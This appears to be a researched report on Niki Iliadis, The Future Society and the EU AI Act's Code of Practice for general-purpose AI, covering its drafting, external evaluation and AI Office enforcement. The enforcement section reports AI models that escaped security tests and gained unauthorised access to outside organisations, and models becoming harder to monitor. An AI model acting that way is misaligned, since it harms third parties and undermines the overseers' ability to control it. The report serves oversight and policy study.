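# Niki Iliadis, The Future Society and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

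## Who Niki Iliadis is and which EU rules are at issue

Niki Iliadis is an AI policy specialist who leads international governance work at The Future Society (TFS), an independent non-profit that operates in the United States and Europe. TFS is among the civil society groups that have tried to shape how the European Union regulates the most capable AI models. The EU regulates these models through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work and which other companies build into their products. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that the models' developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

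Iliadis works mostly on governance beyond the EU. Her colleagues Nick Moës, Frank Ryan, Toni Lorente, Robin Staes-Polet, Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati signed TFS's papers about EU law. The positions in those papers are theirs and the organisation's, and should not be read as hers.

### Career and current post

Before TFS, Iliadis managed the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence in the UK Parliament. Members of the Commons and the Lords run such informal, cross-party groups, which have no power to make law. This one dates from January 2017, according to Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*, and studies the social and economic effects of AI. Her job was to gather evidence on those effects and get it used in national policy. She has degrees in political science from UC Berkeley and in public management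 from the London School of Economics. The OECD AI policy site's profile *Niki Iliadis* also lists earlier work for the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE, the Centre for Public Impact and the US embassy, where she dealt with US-Greek relations.

Her title at TFS has changed several times. The Federation of American Scientists' undated biography, *Niki Iliadis*, describes her as a Senior AI Policy Researcher who supported national AI policies, and is probably the oldest source. By October 2022 she was Director of AI and the Rule of Law. In September 2025 she appeared at a UN General Assembly side event as Director of Global AI Governance, according to Emma Stamm's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM. The Future Society's current staff page, *Niki Iliadis*, says she leads the portfolio on international AI governance,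 including dealings with the OECD, the UN and UNESCO. The page is undated but links to a March 2026 summary of the India AI Impact Summit, so she still held the post then, and no later change is known.

TFS's staff page lists Iliadis as an appointed expert to a "GPAI" working group on innovation and commercialisation. Here GPAI stands for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. In writing about the AI Act, the abbreviation nearly always means general-purpose AI, but her appointment is unrelated to the Act's rules on general-purpose AI.

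She also oversees the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, an annual meeting of officials, companies, academics and civil society. TFS and ELONtech, a European legal observatory on new technologies, founded it in 2019 under the auspices of the Greek presidency. It met at the European Parliament in Brussels in 2022, in Washington in 2023 and in London in 2025. The London meeting drew 140 participants, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), and had the OECD and UNESCO as partners.

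The rest of her portfolio is also global. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* describes work on "red lines" (agreed bans on particular AI uses or behaviours), on systems for sharing warnings about AI incidents across borders, and on helping governments, mainly of middle powers, adopt rules for powerful AI. The organisation's menu lists European AI governance under a separate heading. Lorente is a Senior Associate under that heading, according to Internet Policy Review's *Toni Lorente*. Moës, the executive director, followed the AI Act through its drafting and worked on its enforcement mechanisms, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës*.

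The 2026 entries in The Future Society's *Research and Insights* include a memo on what "state of the art" means in the Code of Practice, a piece on how the Act applies to AI agents, and a report on Europe's dependence on foreign AI. The list doesn't name authors. The resources on Iliadis's own page span the period when experts drafted the Code but include no paper on it.

### What Iliadis has published on EU law

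A search found no talks, posts or papers in which Iliadis discusses the Code of Practice. She may still have discussed it, since people in her position often speak at closed meetings and on panels that leave no transcript.

Niki Iliadis wrote *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2023) with fourteen others. It was launched in Rome in 2022 and appeared in the *European Law Journal* the following year. John Cabot University (2022), which hosted the launch, listed her as a group member and supporting editor. Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser in the European Commission's justice department, was one of the coordinators. The group made ten recommendations, including new laws for AI and sanctions for companies that break them, and planned to present the text at the European Parliament in December 2022.

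The manifesto is a consensus document, so it is hard to tell how much of it is Iliadis's own. Carnegie Council (2022), in a notice with the same title, described seven online meetings, rounds of written redrafting and a final session in October 2022 where the group settled the wording. That was more than a year before the December 2023 political deal that gave the AI Act its chapter on general-purpose models. The manifesto is therefore good evidence that she cared about the enforcement of AI law early on, but not of what she thinks about the Code.

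Her other signed pieces concern the Roundtable. She wrote posts for the OECD's site on the 2023 edition and on the sixth edition, the latter titled *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance* (Iliadis, 2024). Another post there, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, has a bullet point that describes the Act and the Code together as setting red lines, but the post names no author, so the remark cannot be attributed to her. The bans it then lists, such as the one on public social scoring, are part of the Act and do not depend on the Code.

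TFS helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people had signed by its launch in September 2025. In *A 'Global Call for AI Red Lines' Sounds the Alarm*, Field and Welle (2025) reported the campaign's demand that governments agree on limits by 2026, and quoted Iliadis telling reporters that the world would need more than "voluntary pledges". She was talking about a worldwide agreement and companies' own safety policies. The EU's Code is also voluntary, but binding law underlies it, so applying her comment to the Code would need further argument.

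### What the Act requires of model providers

The Act mostly sorts AI by its intended purpose, so software that screens job applicants carries heavier duties than a spam filter. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, explains that this approach ran into trouble with systems such as ChatGPT, which have no single intended purpose and whose users keep finding new uses for them. After intense debate, the EU chose to regulate the underlying models as well as the products that companies build on them.

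Under Article 3, a general-purpose AI model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems, regardless of how its provider sells it. In the Act, a provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before their release.

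Article 53 sets the duties of all providers of such models, which mainly concern information. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

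Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities or reach of the most advanced models, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. Providers of models in this class have the further duties of Article 55:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
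- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

A company that has to meet only Article 53 can do so largely with paperwork and a copyright policy. But Article 55 regulates how a company tests and secures a model, and most of the argument over the Code has been about these duties.

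### How computation decides which duties apply

The EU rules sort AI models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step such as one multiplication. There are two thresholds, with different legal standing.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. It is a rule of thumb for whether a model counts as general-purpose, and it applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the rules if it can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech.

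Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model above the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, has capabilities strong enough to pose systemic risk.

A common estimate gives a model's training computation from two numbers that developers often know early:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to read the token, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter.

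Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the higher threshold, so the provider would face Article 55 as well as Article 53. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data comes to 6.3 × 10^24, well above the lower threshold but below the higher one, so its provider would have only the Article 53 duties, at least at first. The amount of training data matters as well as the model's size, since the 400-billion-parameter model would have stayed under 10^25 if its developer had stopped at 4 trillion tokens.

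The higher computation threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds it may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act such as the number of business users and end users. Critics of a draft of the Code argued in Tech Policy Press that the AI Office could still designate R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to capability, and the Annex lets the Commission deal with cases where the threshold gives the wrong result.

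### The Code's legal basis and the original timetable

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and the Act doesn't explain what terms such as "state of the art" or "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" require a company to do in practice. The EU usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are detailed technical documents from the European standards bodies, but that work had barely started for general-purpose models. As a stopgap, Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The office may invite providers, national authorities, academics and civil society to take part, which is how organisations like TFS came to have a say.

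The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The process should have ended in May 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but the Code came out in July, about three weeks before the duties began.

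Lawyers have interpreted the Code's legal force in different ways. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, but the phrase "presumption of conformity" appears only in connection with standards. A provider that stays outside the Code has to show the Commission an adequate alternative. An April 2025 commentary in Verfassungsblog went further than this wording, arguing that once the Commission adopts the Code through an implementing act, compliance will bring a presumption of conformity, much as it does with a harmonised standard. The commentary is more convincing when it argues that the Code would probably shape how the Commission interprets the duties for all providers, including those that don't sign.

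Under the original timetable, the duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began had until 2 August 2027 to comply. Dipshan's *'General Purpose' AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act* also gives the 2027 date.

A provider's deadline therefore depended heavily on when it released its model. A company that launched a model in June 2025 had more than two years to bring it into compliance, while one that launched a similar model in September 2025 had to comply from the first day, though for most of a year the AI Office could not fine it for falling short. Companies and governments argued for delaying this timetable before the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement was due to start.

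## What The Future Society asked of the Code of Practice and what the final text says

Nick Moës and Frank Ryan published TFS's scheme for regulating general-purpose AI in September 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act and well before drafting of the Code began. By March 2025, the Act was law, the Code was in its third draft, and Amin Oueslati was arguing about a much narrower question, whether companies should have to let outsiders test their most advanced models before release.

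### The 2023 blueprint

The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), by Moës and Ryan, proposed three tiers of regulation. Providers of cutting-edge "Type-II" models would have to meet the full list of requirements. Providers of "Type-I" general-purpose models, the middle tier, would have to meet only some of them, and makers of generative AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models, would have to meet fewer still.

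Moës and Ryan counted about 10 providers of Type-II models, about 14 of Type-I models and more than 400 of generative AI systems. Six companies had models in both of the upper tiers, so those tiers covered about 18 companies in total. Much of the case for tiers depends on these numbers, because a single set of rules would have either heavily burdened hundreds of smaller product makers or done little to regulate the roughly ten companies at the frontier.

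The tiers differ in generality, the range of things a model can do, which Moës and Ryan thought predicted risk fairly well. Generality is hard to measure, so they suggested using training computation as a stand-in. Computation is a major cost, so developers already track it and can predict it. They wanted regulators to keep updating the measure until a better one became available.

The Act places information duties on all model providers and further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) also calls these two levels tiers. The products in the blueprint's lowest tier fall under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. Both schemes use computation as a proxy, Moës and Ryan for generality and the Act for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act's standard rises as the most advanced models improve,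 so a model can fall below it without becoming less general.

The experts who drafted the Code's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be in the upper level, close to the blueprint's ten. They gave that figure in a statement that accompanies the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also urged the Commission to update the computation threshold, warning that hundreds of models might pass it within a few years, a problem the blueprint had anticipated.

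No account of the negotiations has turned up that credits TFS with the Act's design, although negotiators reached their deal less than three months after the blueprint came out. Other people could easily have arrived at tiers and a computation threshold on their own.

### How the experts drafted the Code

Work on the Code began on 30 September 2024, and the plan was to finish four rounds of drafting by April 2025, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The AI Office picked the thirteen experts for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and made them chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it internally. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures,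 and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

In a typical round, the chairs wrote a draft, the roughly 1,000 participants commented through a survey and in meetings, and the chairs revised the text. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the survey on the first draft 354 and the survey on the second 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

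The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December. The third came out on 11 March 2025, about a month late. In it, the chairs dropped the numerical performance indicators of earlier drafts and set out 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk. Participants had until 30 March to comment on this draft, the last one made public before the final text came out on 10 July. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, and the Commission approved the final text just before the Act's duties began on 2 August, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*.

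What happened between March and July is in dispute. Ten days before the Code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and had shown the latest text only to them. They argued that officials had come to judge the Code's success by whether Big Tech signed it, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. Nemitz had by then retired from the Commission.

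In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS also complained of a closed-door process with industry. Some members of the European Parliament objected to weaker risk assessment and last-minute cuts to public transparency, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

It is hard to tell how much the companies gained. Nemitz and Oueslati don't name a clause that changed under pressure. The final text requires signatories (providers that have committed to follow the Code) to publish summaries of their safety reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. But the third draft's commitment on public transparency already had a similar condition. If someone removed a stronger version later, it was probably in a text the public never saw.

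### What signatories of the safety chapter have to do

The Code has three chapters, and most of the controversy was about the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The final version of that chapter has ten commitments, built around a cycle that a company must complete before it puts a model on the market.

The company begins by writing a framework, a document that explains how it will manage systemic risk. It then lists the systemic risks that its model could pose. Four of them are compulsory for every model:

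- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each risk, the company imagines concrete scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the result with criteria it set in advance. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable capability levels, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may have to restrict or withhold the model.

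So the company decides for itself which risks are acceptable. The AI Office can see its reasoning in an unredacted framework and in a report on each model. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

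Signatories must also report serious incidents involving their models. The deadline for a first report is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

To prevent model theft, the third draft required signatories to reach at least "SL3", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. In the final text, signatories set their own security goal, which must cover insiders and attackers who are not working for a state. The glossary describes the non-state attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Signatories have to plan for theft by a foreign government only if they expect it.

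### External evaluation

TFS responded to the third draft with a paper, *Closing the Gap*, which made five recommendations for improving the draft. A search found neither the paper's text nor that of an op-ed on the Code mentioned in TFS's November 2024 newsletter. The summary on TFS's site refers to "five key areas" without naming them, so it is unclear whether the chairs adopted any of the recommendations.

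The closest substitute is *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement by Lisa Soder of the think tank interface and Oueslati, who signed it as a senior associate at TFS. Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that the Code should require external evaluation, meaning that people independent of the provider test the model's risks. Interface published the statement on 20 March 2025, nine days after the Code's third draft. It may overlap with TFS's own paper, but it is not a summary of it.

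They called this the most contentious measure of the drafting process. The earlier drafts seem to have gone further than the third, since LexisNexis reported in March 2025 that the third draft narrowed third-party evaluation and allowed a grace period until November 2025. Under that draft, signatories would obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before release, unless a model counted as sufficiently safe. After release, they would enable outsiders to explore the model further. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, complained that the role of external evaluations was still unclear.

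Industry still thought the measure went too far. Technology trade bodies called the external assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act’s new GPAI code out finally*. More broadly, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, warned in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, that a Code stricter than the Act would disadvantage the companies that signed it.

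That argument has some basis in the law. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, but it doesn't specify who must do the testing. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A company could reasonably conclude that the Act lets it choose. The reply would be that the Code is voluntary and is meant to turn vague duties into definite ones. Still, fewer companies will sign if signing brings extra work that non-signatories avoid.

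Soder and Oueslati defended external testing mainly by pointing to incentives. A company that tests its own model both designs the tests and judges the results, and methods for testing AI are unsettled enough that it has a lot of freedom to choose convenient ones. They cited the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing. They also noted that EU law already requires outside checks on medical devices, machinery and the largest online platforms, and asked why AI models should be exempt when syringes and boilers are not.

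The comparison with Boeing works well because US regulators had delegated much of the certification of its aircraft to the company's own staff. Enron and Wirecard are awkward for the argument because both had external auditors, who approved their accounts for years. Those cases suggest that outside scrutiny helps only if the outsiders are competent and don't depend on the company's goodwill.

They also argued on economic grounds that external testing would help European business. Small firms that build on a large company's model usually have to accept its terms and can't afford to examine the model themselves. One independent evaluation of the model could spare many customers the work, at little cost to a developer that spends millions or billions on training. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if customers can see the results. Under the final Code, the AI Office receives the evaluators'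 reports, but developers must publish a summary only where systemic risk makes one necessary.

Soder and Oueslati addressed one of their three recommendations to the Code itself. They wanted external assessment to be the default, with an exemption only for companies that find no qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final text partly meets this recommendation. Signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release. A company that fails to find any may go ahead without them only if it started looking early and allows for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The text gives a public call lasting 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of such a search.

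But a second exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. A company must show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full process or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. A company can therefore use an older model as the reference even if no outsider tested it, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption should matter most for smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, since a new flagship will normally outscore its predecessors and so need external evaluation.

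The final text also narrows what outsiders must examine. Soder and Oueslati wanted an independent review of the provider's risk management as well as tests of the model. The third draft's wording, "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", could cover both. Of the two, the final chapter requires only the model evaluations, and providers are to arrange outside review of their wider risk management "as appropriate".

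Their second recommendation was that the AI Office should oversee the evaluators and set up an accreditation scheme. The chapter contains no such scheme. It says evaluators must be financially independent of the company and sets out the qualifications they need, which are expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security. But the company chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office. Given Enron and Wirecard, this is probably the weakest part of the arrangement. The third recommendation was that the AI Office and member states should fund a market for evaluators and build up government testing teams. A code for companies could not settle this, because it was about public spending.

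The chapter does require that evaluators get adequate time, computing power and information. The suggested minimum time is 20 business days in most cases. A company that spends four weeks searching for evaluators and four weeks on testing therefore has to plan for the evaluation well before the release date. Where appropriate, evaluators can inspect the model's written reasoning and get a version with the fewest safeguards, which matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can seem less capable than it is. The chapter does not define how much access is "adequate", however, and companies and evaluators are likely to disagree about it.

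After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. Similarly safe models are again exempt. Signatories may not take legal action against evaluators or cut off their access in retaliation for testing or published findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. They also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Researchers who find faults in commercial AI products often have no such protection.

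Neither side got everything it wanted. WITNESS welcomed the role the final text gives to external evaluation, while CCIA said the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", as IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) reported.

### Fundamental rights

The other main dispute was about which risks companies must examine. In the third draft, the chairs moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list that companies could consider or ignore. The same list included risks from child sexual abuse material and from intimate images shared without consent.

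The chairs accepted that these risks were serious, but they made the change because they thought other rules dealt with them better, including the Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The Act's definition of systemic risk partly supported them, because it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a hiring tool can discriminate without using one of those models.

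Civil society groups protested in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that the Code was in danger of falling short of the framework the Act had set up (CDT, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, similarly told the AI Office that the draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act.

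The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) answered the chairs' legal argument directly in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that existing digital laws do not deal with the rights risks that arise from the models themselves. It also cited research showing that larger language models understood African American English better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. If prejudice can grow with scale, it is harder to argue that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. This is a good reply to the argument from the definition, although a single line of research can't show that most rights risks grow with scale.

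Some critics thought the compulsory list was already too broad. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, objected to two of the draft's systemic-risk categories. In its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft*, it referred to risks defined "outside of an established scientific consensus" and regretted that the chairs no longer encouraged larger companies to share their evaluations.

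The final text is a compromise. Every signatory must now consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, with examples such as discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But fundamental rights are not among the four risks that a company must treat as systemic regardless of what it finds. A company can look into discrimination and decide that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. It then has no duty to bring in external evaluators for discrimination, since they test only for the systemic risks that the company has identified. It does have to describe to the AI Office how it reached its conclusion, which it did not have to do for a risk it could ignore.

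TFS does not seem to have taken a public side in this dispute. No statement on it from TFS, Oueslati or Iliadis has turned up, and it is unclear whether TFS signed the joint letter. Soder and Oueslati cited protecting citizens' rights as a reason for external testing, but they did not say in that statement which risks testers should look for.

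## How the AI Office enforces the rules and what Iliadis and her colleagues say about it

The AI Office starts with information that companies provide. Providers count their own training computation, assess their own risks and, under the Code, pick their own external evaluators. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had the power to check this information, and the Commission can fine providers that break the rules.

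### From notification to fines

Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or after it learns that the model will. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends.

The AI Office can then ask for documents and information under Article 91. If these aren't enough to determine whether the provider complies, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office.

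An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how such an evaluation works. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission may demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that it cannot prepare for the tests.

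The Commission can bring in outside experts, and must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider in at least the previous twelve months. It may keep a standing list of experts. Soder and Oueslati had wanted the Office to accredit evaluators. The list is a step towards that, but it covers only the Commission's own evaluations, not the tests that companies arrange under the Code.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as stopping a release, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only prima facie evidence of a breach to order them.

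Formal proceedings can lead to a fine. The Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the ceiling as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × turnover) and €15 million

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. At a turnover of €500 million, 3% equals €15 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, although the Act also requires fines to be proportionate.

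Under Article 101, the same maximum fine applies to a provider that withholds information, refuses access to its model or ignores a required measure, so a provider can't reduce the fine it risks by refusing to cooperate.

### What signing the Code changes

By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

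Signing the Code mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. The Commission has said it will check whether signatories keep to the Code, while other providers have to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures. Those providers can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

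TFS's own staff describe a stronger benefit than the wording of Articles 53 and 55 provides. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that compliance with the Code brings a presumption of conformity. Under either reading, signing does not protect a company from investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and are the first companies that may face formal proceedings.

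### Staff, money and a wider remit

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If only 5 to 15 providers have models with systemic risk, as the Code's drafters expected, the unit has roughly three to eight people for each. That may be enough to read reports, but it is a small number for testing frontier models independently.

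The Office is also buying technical help through a €9.08 million tender, part of which is for evaluating AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight, often by using other software. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents takes deep expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

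The Digital Omnibus on AI widened the Office's authority from models to some of the products built on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how supervision is divided for the Act's bans and transparency rules. The Office supervises an AI system if the same company provides both the system and the underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is built into a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems.

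So the Office would supervise a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, but a national authority would normally supervise a start-up's product built on the same model. A separate implementing regulation sets out the procedure for cases about AI systems. It was still a draft when the Future of Life Institute commented on it in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

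### What the Office has done since August 2026

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. AFP reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that more than 30 companies around the world got requests, mostly about safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

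Two incidents had already made enforcement more urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post, according to 高's article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

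*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. External evaluation was the measure that companies and civil society fought over most during the drafting of the Code.

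In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A search found no reports up to 6 December of a completed evaluation, a required measure or a fine under the new powers.

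A case would face a serious legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have doubted that the Act covers such failures.

Much may depend on whether the models were already on the EU market. If they were, the provider had a continuing duty to assess and reduce their risks, and the exemption would be harder to invoke. If they were not, the Commission would probably have to show that the breach exposed a fault in how the provider handles its released models. A strict reading of the exemption would leave a large gap in the rules, since a model that escapes from a test can harm outsiders as much as one already on the market.

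### Iliadis's record on enforcement

No statement by Iliadis about the AI Office or its powers has turned up. The Future Society lists several pieces on enforcement on her staff page without naming who wrote them. They are better evidence of the work she oversees than of her personal views.

One summarises the 2022 Athens Roundtable at the European Parliament, which focused on implementing and enforcing AI governance. The short description on her page doesn't mention the AI Act, though it may well have come up, since Parliament was working on its position on the Act at the time. For another piece, TFS asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten possible mechanisms for governing AI. *How to Set Red Lines in the Real World* sets out priorities for turning shared principles into enforceable limits.

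At the 2025 Roundtable on serious AI incidents, participants called for standardised reporting, secure data sharing and better monitoring. The AI Office faces the same practical problems, but the description of the event is about global cooperation and contains no recommendation on EU law.

As an organisation, TFS has been more direct about the EU. In an open letter to EU leaders in autumn 2026, TFS and two other non-profits, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with every further step needed, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report about computation and test results. It is unclear whether Iliadis had any part in the letter.

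The demand for verification addresses the right problem. The implementing regulation gives the Commission wide access to models, but the Commission still needs people who can use that access and spot when a company's figures are wrong.

Moës has a formal role in the system that TFS wants to strengthen. Uuk names him as vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, whose members the Commission can appoint directly as evaluators. The Act requires members to be independent of AI providers, which doesn't bar them from running a non-profit that campaigns for enforcement. A company under investigation might still object if Moës took part in its case.

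### Why her colleagues think the rules fit agents poorly

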